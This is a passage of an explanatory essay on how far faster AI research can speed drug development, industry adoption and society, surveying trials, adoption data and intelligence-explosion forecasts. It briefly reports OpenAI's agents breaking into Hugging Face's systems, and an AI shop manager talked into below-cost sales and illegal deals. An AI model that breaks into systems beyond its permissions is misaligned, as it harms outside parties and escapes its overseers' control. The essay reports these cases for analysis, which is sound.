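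People had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. An upgraded researcher who made strong choices more often might therefore stay useful for longer. But the models' score on the moments when people had chosen badly rose by 13 percentage points in five months, and no method of raising human intelligence has shown a comparable rate of improvement.

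## Can businesses and institutions keep up with faster research?

Outside AI research, most discoveries have to go through trials, regulatory approval, manufacturing and adoption by customers before they change anything, and faster research doesn't by itself speed up these steps. The partnership argument therefore depends on businesses and institutions becoming faster too.

### One drug's route to patients

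Lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. It grew out of work on a genetic mutation that Swedish researchers described in 2001. American regulators gave it full approval in 2023.

Christopher van Dyck and colleagues describe the decisive trial in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2023). Screening 5,967 people to find 1,795 suitable participants took two years, partly during the pandemic. Each participant then received infusions of lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. The drug slowed patients' decline by 27%.

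Lecanemab came into use slowly after it was approved. Before prescribing it, a doctor had to confirm that the patient had amyloid, usually with a brain scan or a spinal fluid sample. Patients then needed an infusion every two weeks and repeated scans to check for swelling or bleeding in the brain. Eisai, which developed the drug, had hoped to have 10,000 Americans on it by the end of March 2024, but in late January only about 2,000 were. Clinics had to find staff and scanner time, and some doctors doubted that the benefit justified the risks.

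More intelligence could have shortened much of this history. For example, software that searched medical records well might have found the participants in a few months. But Alzheimer's disease progresses slowly, so researchers would still have had to wait to see whether the drug made a difference. The table extends the example to any drug that also needs a new factory.

| Stage | What more intelligence could shorten | What would still take time |
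|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiments | Choosing experiments and analysing results | Cells and animals responding |
| Clinical trials | Designing the trial and finding participants | The disease changing, and side effects appearing |
| Approval | Preparing and reading the evidence | Outside experts and the public responding |
| Financing | Assessing the risks | Investors agreeing to bear them |
| Factory and power supply | Design, planning and permit applications | Making, delivering and installing equipment |
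| Reorganising clinics | Planning new procedures and teaching them | Staff practising and agreeing to the changes |
| Patients' decisions | Explaining the evidence | Patients deciding what they want |

Upgrading researchers would mostly help with the first two stages. To speed up the later stages in the same way, a society would also have to upgrade nurses, builders, officials and patients, or let machines do more of their work.

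### Long delays and limited capacity

A long delay doesn't necessarily stop progress from accelerating. Suppose the number of good new drugs that laboratories find each year doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. If every drug takes ten years to reach patients, the number reaching them each year will double at the same shrinking intervals, but ten years later.

Limited capacity is a more serious problem, as it is when AI researchers run short of chips. If hospitals can run only 20 large trials a year, finding more than 20 promising drugs a year won't help patients until there are more trial staff and volunteers.

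Better choices can get more out of the same capacity, but the gain is limited. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials eventually wins approval, so even perfect choices about which drugs to test could raise the number of approvals at most tenfold.

Delay matters more when a product has to help with the next round of research, as a memory drug would. AI companies largely avoid this problem because they are the first to use their own products, but they still need buildings and electricity.

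Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from applying for a grid connection to starting operation, compared with less than two years in 2008. The physical limits on building had not changed, so much of the extra time was probably avoidable. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre after 122 days of work, by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. Other companies can do the same only while suitable buildings and turbines are available. The investor Cahn predicted in *AI in 2026* that many data-centre projects would fall behind schedule during the year.

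Faster research can also make investors more cautious. A factory that costs $1 billion and earns $200 million a year takes five years to pay for itself. If a better process makes it obsolete after three, its owners lose $400 million. Investors may therefore wait for the technology to stabilize before building, unless equipment becomes as cheap and easy to replace as Vinge expected.

### How far can intelligence shorten the wait?

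In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei asked how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce, and he named several factors that could limit its benefits. Experiments and machinery take time to run, and researchers may lack the data they need. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. People also restrict what an AI system may do, through laws and their own habits, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

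Amodei thought these limits would matter most at first. Over time, he expected AI to get around most of them, for example by designing experiments that need fewer animals or by building better laboratory equipment. He predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps that can't go faster took no more than a tenth of the original time. The decisive lecanemab trial and an earlier one each followed patients for 18 months. Together, these follow-up periods took three of the 22 years between the discovery of the mutation and full approval. Even if everything else had happened instantly, the whole process could have gone only about seven times as fast. This doesn't refute Amodei, who was predicting the pace of biology as a whole, but it shows how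 much a few slow trials can limit a speedup.

He replies that better drugs would need shorter and simpler trials. Statistical theory supports part of this. The number of participants a trial needs falls with the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so a drug twice as effective as lecanemab might have needed about 450 people instead of 1,795. Researchers could have recruited them much sooner, but would have waited just as long for patients on the placebo to decline.

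Regulators can sometimes save time by accepting an early sign of benefit. American regulators gave lecanemab provisional approval six months before full approval because it removed amyloid. They had done the same in 2021 for aducanumab, another amyloid drug, although its two large trials gave conflicting results. Biogen, which sold aducanumab, abandoned it in 2024. An early sign helps only when it reliably predicts whether patients will do better, and researchers usually need long trials to find that out.

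Institutions can also move quickly without anyone becoming more intelligent. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech took about eleven months to get from the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus to emergency authorisation of a vaccine in the United States. Governments ordered doses in advance, the companies began making the vaccine before they knew it worked, and tens of thousands of people volunteered for the trial. The virus was spreading so fast that, within months, enough participants had fallen ill to compare the vaccine and placebo groups. Few discoveries attract that much money and agreement, and a dementia drug trial can't produce results so quickly because the disease develops slowly.

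### Why electric motors took forty years

The economic historian Paul David described an earlier case of slow reorganisation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Factories often had several floors so that machines could stand close to the shaft.

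Many factory owners first used electricity only to replace the steam engine. They saved some money but kept the shafts, the belts and the old layout. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then put up lighter buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and run one machine without turning everything else.

Public power stations opened in New York and London in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s. David found that the spread of motors statistically accounted for about half of this acceleration.

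Old factories still worked, so owners had little reason to tear them down, and electricity was expensive at first. Engineers also had to work out how to design a good electric factory. More intelligence would have helped the engineers most. It might also have made electricity cheaper sooner, but a sensible owner might still have waited for an old factory to wear out.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why official statistics can miss this kind of work. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year, and the firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10% because the statistics mostly don't count the new procedures as output. Three years later, all 100 employees return to production and make 130 units. Measured productivity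 then jumps, although the gain took three years of work to produce.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that if the statistics had included such investments related to computers and software, American productivity would have been about 16% higher by the end of 2017. Their explanation makes early results hard to interpret, because productivity also falls when a firm wastes money on a useless technology. The two cases can be distinguished only by whether productivity later rises.

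### What firms report today

The US Census Bureau regularly asks American businesses whether they have used AI in any part of their work in the past two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half. The share is a poor measure of how deeply firms have changed, because a business can answer yes if one employee drafted a letter with a chatbot, and a bakery counts as much as a carmaker.

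*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey for the consultancy McKinsey that asked about this more directly. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, about four times the Census figure. However, the samples are very different. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

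| McKinsey respondents reporting that | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their large organisation was scaling AI agents | 27% | 40% |
| Their smaller organisation was scaling AI agents | about 22% | 22% |
| AI had added to the organisation's operating profit | about 37% | 37% |

"Large" means more than $1 billion in revenue, and "scaling" means going beyond trials. Eight in ten people who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but the share of organisations reporting a gain in profit did not rise. Chui, who co-wrote the survey, says costs have also become an issue, and about a fifth of respondents said the running costs of AI had limited its use.

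Respondents also tend to expect change sooner than it comes. In 2025, 32% thought AI would reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

These results resemble the early years of electric motors, but they don't prove that AI will follow the same course. A company whose profit from AI doubled still counts only once in the 37%, so that share can stay flat while the gains grow. The answers are also opinions, and few managers can say exactly how much of a year's profit came from AI.

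About 6% of respondents said AI produced at least 5% of their organisation's profit and had brought significant value. Nearly three-quarters of these "high performers" had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits David's history, but there were only 92 high performers, and successful companies may have more money and better managers for such projects.

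Agents are also least common in the most physical work. IDM reports that 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling agents in IT, but only 3% in manufacturing. Neither survey covered whether companies now bring new products to market sooner, which would be a better test of whether business is speeding up.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three steps: inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower step of people and organisations adopting them. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster research removes only the limit on invention.

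One good reason for the delays is that new tools need to be tested for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the problem first.

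In a guide to their argument, published on the site AI as Normal Technology, they add that earlier technology has sped up many of the easier steps. The remaining steps often depend on regulation or on agreement between many parties. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. In law and science, competition can also cancel out the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the case may not end any sooner.

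Researchers disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users tried one on any given day. Use rose quickly when GPT-5 began choosing the model for them, so some obstacles to adoption disappear as soon as a company improves its product.

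In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan estimated that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that people get about a quarter more done while using it. Both sides can be right because they measure different things.

Narayanan also argues that slow adoption holds back invention. Self-driving cars took decades to develop partly because they had to learn on real roads, and he expects other AI systems to need similar experience. If so, slow adoption would delay AI research as well as its benefits. A central question in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* is whether developers could build human-level AI in an "ivory tower". AI can improve a long way at programming and mathematics without real-world experience, because a computer can check the results,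 but it probably can't at managing a factory.

The comparison with electricity is imperfect because an electric motor couldn't help an owner redesign the factory. A capable AI system could plan the new layout, write the training course and answer employees' questions at any hour, so adoption could speed up along with the technology. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the important limits lie outside the AI system, in laws and institutions, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself recursively.

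### Companies run by AI

New companies might avoid the reorganisation by starting with AI in charge. Scott Alexander imagined an extreme version in Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?*, in which a battery maker replaces its inventor with software, then its workers with robots, and then its chief executive with an algorithm. An automated investment fund owns the company, and its customers are other automated companies. Each change makes business sense by itself, but in the end almost no human has to decide anything.

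Such an economy would remove several of the slow steps listed in the earlier table. An automated investor could finance a project in seconds, and an automated customer could switch suppliers the same day. Alexander imagined a mining company and a robot maker that trade only with each other, though he thought this would happen only by accident, because companies exist to provide something people want.

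He didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. One of his readers objected that the economy can change only as fast as people put AI in charge, so human pace would again limit change, but at an earlier point.

The less extreme version is more plausible. In February 2026, Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* quoted the trading firm Citadel Securities, which argued that an AI system's ability to improve itself doesn't mean that businesses will adopt it at an increasing rate. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's view that economies advance largely because new firms drive out old ones. An established insurer might take ten years to change its procedures, but a new competitor could drive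 it out of business sooner by offering the same policy for half the price.

Even so, a new company that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year will take between five and six years to reach half. It also needs suppliers, a bank account and someone who can be held legally responsible. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that people too easily assume competition will remove court cases, regulation and old computer systems.

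In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs tried out an AI manager by letting a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude found suppliers and set prices, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts and it sold some items below cost. In a second phase, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, but staff could still persuade them to consider foolish or illegal deals. Today's models are considerably more capable, so the early losses are weak evidence of what is possible now. The improvement between phases is more informative, though a snack shop has few of a drug company's problems.

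A drug company run entirely by AI would save time on meetings, hiring and internal politics. It would still have to wait 18 months for the results of a dementia trial, and the regulator would not review its application any faster. A software company could save far more time, particularly if its customers were other machines. New firms could therefore help some industries speed up a lot while hospitals and power grids lagged behind.

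### Steps that people keep slow on purpose

Some delays are deliberate. A patient who joins a trial needs time to read about the risks, ask questions and talk to her family. An AI system can explain the risks more clearly, but it can't consent for her. Residents near a proposed power plant get time to object, and an official signs the permit so that someone is accountable if something goes wrong.

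These steps often take longer than their purpose requires. If an ethics committee meets once a month, a researcher may wait four weeks for two hours of discussion. A committee that met whenever it had an application could remove most of that wait without weakening the review. Giving patients only ten minutes to decide whether to join a study would also save time, but it would undermine informed consent.

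Upgraded officials could read and decide faster, but this would not help the people affected understand the decisions. If a regulator could review a thousand proposals in a day, residents with ordinary abilities couldn't object to most of them in time. The regulator would have to choose between waiting for the residents and deciding without them.

AI companies themselves have slowed down for safety. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until late August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances. Chips and researchers were available during OpenAI's pause,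 so the company delayed by choice rather than because of a technical limit.

Voluntary pauses are hard to maintain when a competitor may carry on, so some people want governments to step in. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he accepts that its economic effects have been ordinary so far but thinks its dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

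Kapoor and Narayanan consider such restrictions costly and hard to enforce, because the methods for building AI are widely known. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. They also point out that an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator, so slow adoption gives much less protection against misuse than against sudden unemployment.

Their position still depends partly on deliberate limits. They want people to keep control of AI systems and think companies will have good business reasons to supervise them. So they are partly recommending slow adoption as well as predicting it. A government that thought it was losing a race could shorten its reviews, and a company could let AI agents approve each other's work. Either change would speed up adoption immediately, but it might take years to learn which abandoned checks had been preventing harm.

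## How fast an acceleration do forecasters expect?

Forecasters disagree about how much slow institutions will hold back faster research, and many don't address the question. Some give a date by which AI will be able to do a certain kind of work, while others estimate how fast technology will change after that. The date doesn't determine the speed, because a company could automate all its research in 2028 and then find that each advance takes as long as the last.

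### Merging with machines by 2045

The best-known forecast that relies on upgraded humans comes from Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with AI around 2045, which he calls the Singularity. Nanotechnology would connect the brain to extra layers of artificial neurons running on remote computers, giving people millions of times the computing power they were born with.

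He gets his dates by extending long trends, mainly the falling price of computing. Under what he calls the law of accelerating returns, each advance makes the next one easier to design. When he wrote the book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every 16 months, a little slower than the yearly doubling he described in 2002.

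Kurzweil's chart of this trend since 1939 is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the doubling time has stayed about the same. By the definition used here, that is steady growth, with a feedback strength γ near zero. His forecast doesn't require anything more, since he expects steady growth to reach an extraordinary level by 2045 and says the rate of change won't become infinite.

He expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as the transition happens, which he thinks would remove much of the delay caused by the pace of human work. But he puts 16 years between human-level AI and the merger, and for much of that time people with ordinary brains would still be running the trials and approving the devices. The price of computing is also a poor guide to when surgeons could safely connect a healthy brain to a computer.

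### Loops through software, chips and factories

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines what happens once AI has taken over the work of improving AI. AI might improve only the software, or also the chip technology, or robots might build the chip factories as well. None of these scenarios requires upgraded humans. The last column of the table shows how far "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for software efficiency, could grow before physical limits stopped it.

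| What AI has taken over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | Training a new model, about three months | about 50% | 10^12 times |
| Software and chip research | Producing enough of the new chips, many months | about 75% | 10^18 times |
| All of this and chip production | Building factories, years | about 90% | 10^23 times |

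The software figure depends on the estimates of returns to research discussed earlier, some of which are above 1 and some below. The case for the widest loop is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots in the same time, so their number doubles at a steady rate if materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own design, even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the last.

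Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. This omission matters most for the 90% figure, because the loop with the strongest feedback is also the one that people could most easily delay. A company can retrain a model in its own data centre, but a chip factory needs land, permits, electricity and hundreds of suppliers.

Forecast speeds vary widely even without those obstacles. In Davidson and colleagues' gradual scenario, software alone is too weak to drive the acceleration, and the wider loop starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before speeding up. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then stalls until better chips arrive. At the extreme, they find it conceivable that effective compute could double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years.

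Two related works forecast the effect on technology more broadly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model reached a singularity within six years. They argue that this can happen despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But Ord's objection to infinite growth applies here too, so the six-year result is better read as a sign of strong feedback in the model than as a prediction of when a singularity will happen.

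### Dating the automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on an earlier step, the "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

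Their favourite method starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimates that engineers at AI companies now work twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

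The forecast date depends surprisingly little on how much AI speeds up engineers today. If they now work only 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is about two years later, in 2030. Assuming that the gain doubles every ten months instead of five has nearly the same effect. The evidence for the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, and people have badly misjudged their own speed before. Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration would undermine the trend only if it has been growing.

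They also extrapolate AI companies' revenue and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task AI can complete, measured in human working time. The time horizon is the hardest of these to use. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that in the group's earlier model, the setting that determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33.

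Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him almost the same date. But he and his colleagues chose the inputs themselves, and they admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

The group forecasts how long AI will take, after the automated coder, to match the best human experts at virtually all mental work. Its August model allows for the time needed to retrain an AI before a new algorithm can help, which makes the fastest transitions less likely. Halstead also gives a 25% chance that unforeseen sequential steps would prevent a transition of less than six months.

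All these dates assume that progress goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government limited training, or more companies paused as OpenAI did in 2026, the automated coder could arrive years late, and the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### The September 2026 warning

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work underlies modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

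Stan reports that some of their "tentative extrapolations" have AI carrying out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Clark (2026) had already expressed a similar view in May, writing in *Import AI 455* that he reluctantly believes AI research will be automated from end to end in the present period.

Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but copies of a capable system could add the equivalent of millions more. The September paper argues that this could compress years of AI progress into months or less. In one scenario, a year's advances take weeks (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*).

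The researchers call this far from certain. Olson lists obstacles they name, including too little compute, tasks that are hard to automate, diminishing returns and slow training runs. These all arise inside the laboratory, but MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian account of the paper, mentions that new technologies might still be delayed while companies build supply chains. The researchers also want governments to consider a speed limit on AI capabilities, so they treat the pace as partly a matter of choice.

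### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April–May 2026 survey. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' two figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050.

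Part of the gap between this date and 2028 exists because the two forecasts define their milestones differently. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An automated coder only has to replace software engineers, so both dates could be right.

The panel also judged how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that its impact will rank with that of electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. The chances for agriculture and the rise of humans add up to 35%, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that follows from the experts' other answers. Some of them seem to expect enormous changes from AI that falls short of AGI, although the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 35% is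 a sum of averages and the 20% comes from medians.

Experts disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts still fell far short of the predictions of AI companies' leaders.

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds that, once AI did most research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. This forecast doesn't cover when AI will reach that point, so someone could agree with it and still expect AGI in 2050.

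| Forecast | Mainly about | Main figure | Method | Human-paced steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Arrival | Human-level AI by 2029, merger around 2045 | Trends in computing | Upgraded people adapt quickly |
| Davidson and colleagues | Speed | 50–90% chance of acceleration | Returns to research | Left out of the odds |
| Lifland and colleagues | Arrival | Automated coder around 2028 | Coding speed, task length, revenue | No deliberate slowdown |
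| September paper | Both | Long AI projects by mid-2028, then years of progress in months | Benchmark trends and company data | Supply chains may take time |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Arrival | AGI in 2050, if before 2100 | Survey | Each panellist decides |

### The same date, decades apart

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will be doing all AI research by 2030 and will then need one year to design a robot that can do most factory work.

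One forecaster thinks companies will test, build and install the robots in two years, so she expects them in most factories by 2033. The other thinks this will take 20 years, because suppliers have to build new plants, inspectors have to certify the machines, and owners will wait for their old equipment to wear out. He expects the robots in most factories by 2051. If the next generation has to be built in those factories and takes just as long, she expects it in 2036 and he expects it in 2072.

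The two forecasters agree about AI, and nothing that happens in a laboratory before 2030 could show which of them is right. The first resembles those who expect a century of progress in a few years, which is possible only if physical and social steps speed up too. The second is close to the normal-technology position.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters considered several hypothetical scenarios and forecast both how much progress would accelerate and how that would affect society. Asking both questions lets researchers tell whether two people disagree about the technology or about its effects, though 18 people are too few to represent the field.

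### How earlier forecasts fared

Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it wouldn't arrive before 2005, but the rest of his forecast is still undecided, as is Kurzweil's forecast for 2029.

Panels have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

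The 2026 panel may have made the same mistake. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, with 80% success. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

Forecasters who expected rapid progress have overestimated its speed. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. Lifland and colleagues now judge that events have moved at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. When they wrote it, they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research. China also has not combined its AI projects as the scenario described.

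Published wording can also be bolder than what the forecaster believed. In Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, as printed, he expected a change more dramatic than the coming of farming and industry. In the last draft he sent the magazine, he wrote that such a change "may" come and would be "just as dramatic".

### Why benchmarks don't test the claim

These results show which forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, but not whether progress speeds itself up. Suppose a panel expects the length of task AI can do to double every year, and it actually doubles every four months. AI can then do tasks four times as long as the panel expected after one year, and 16 times as long after two. The panel's error keeps growing even though the doubling time stays the same.

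Companies can also get a surprising result by using more chips, even if AI doesn't help with the research. The ability to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad adds to the feedback only if it also helps to build better AI, which the Olympiad doesn't measure.

A scenario's pace so far also doesn't show whether progress will speed up beyond an exponential. Lifland and colleagues expect progress to look exponential for some time and speed up beyond that only as the automated coder gets closer. Until then, their model predicts much the same test scores as one in which growth stays exponential forever.
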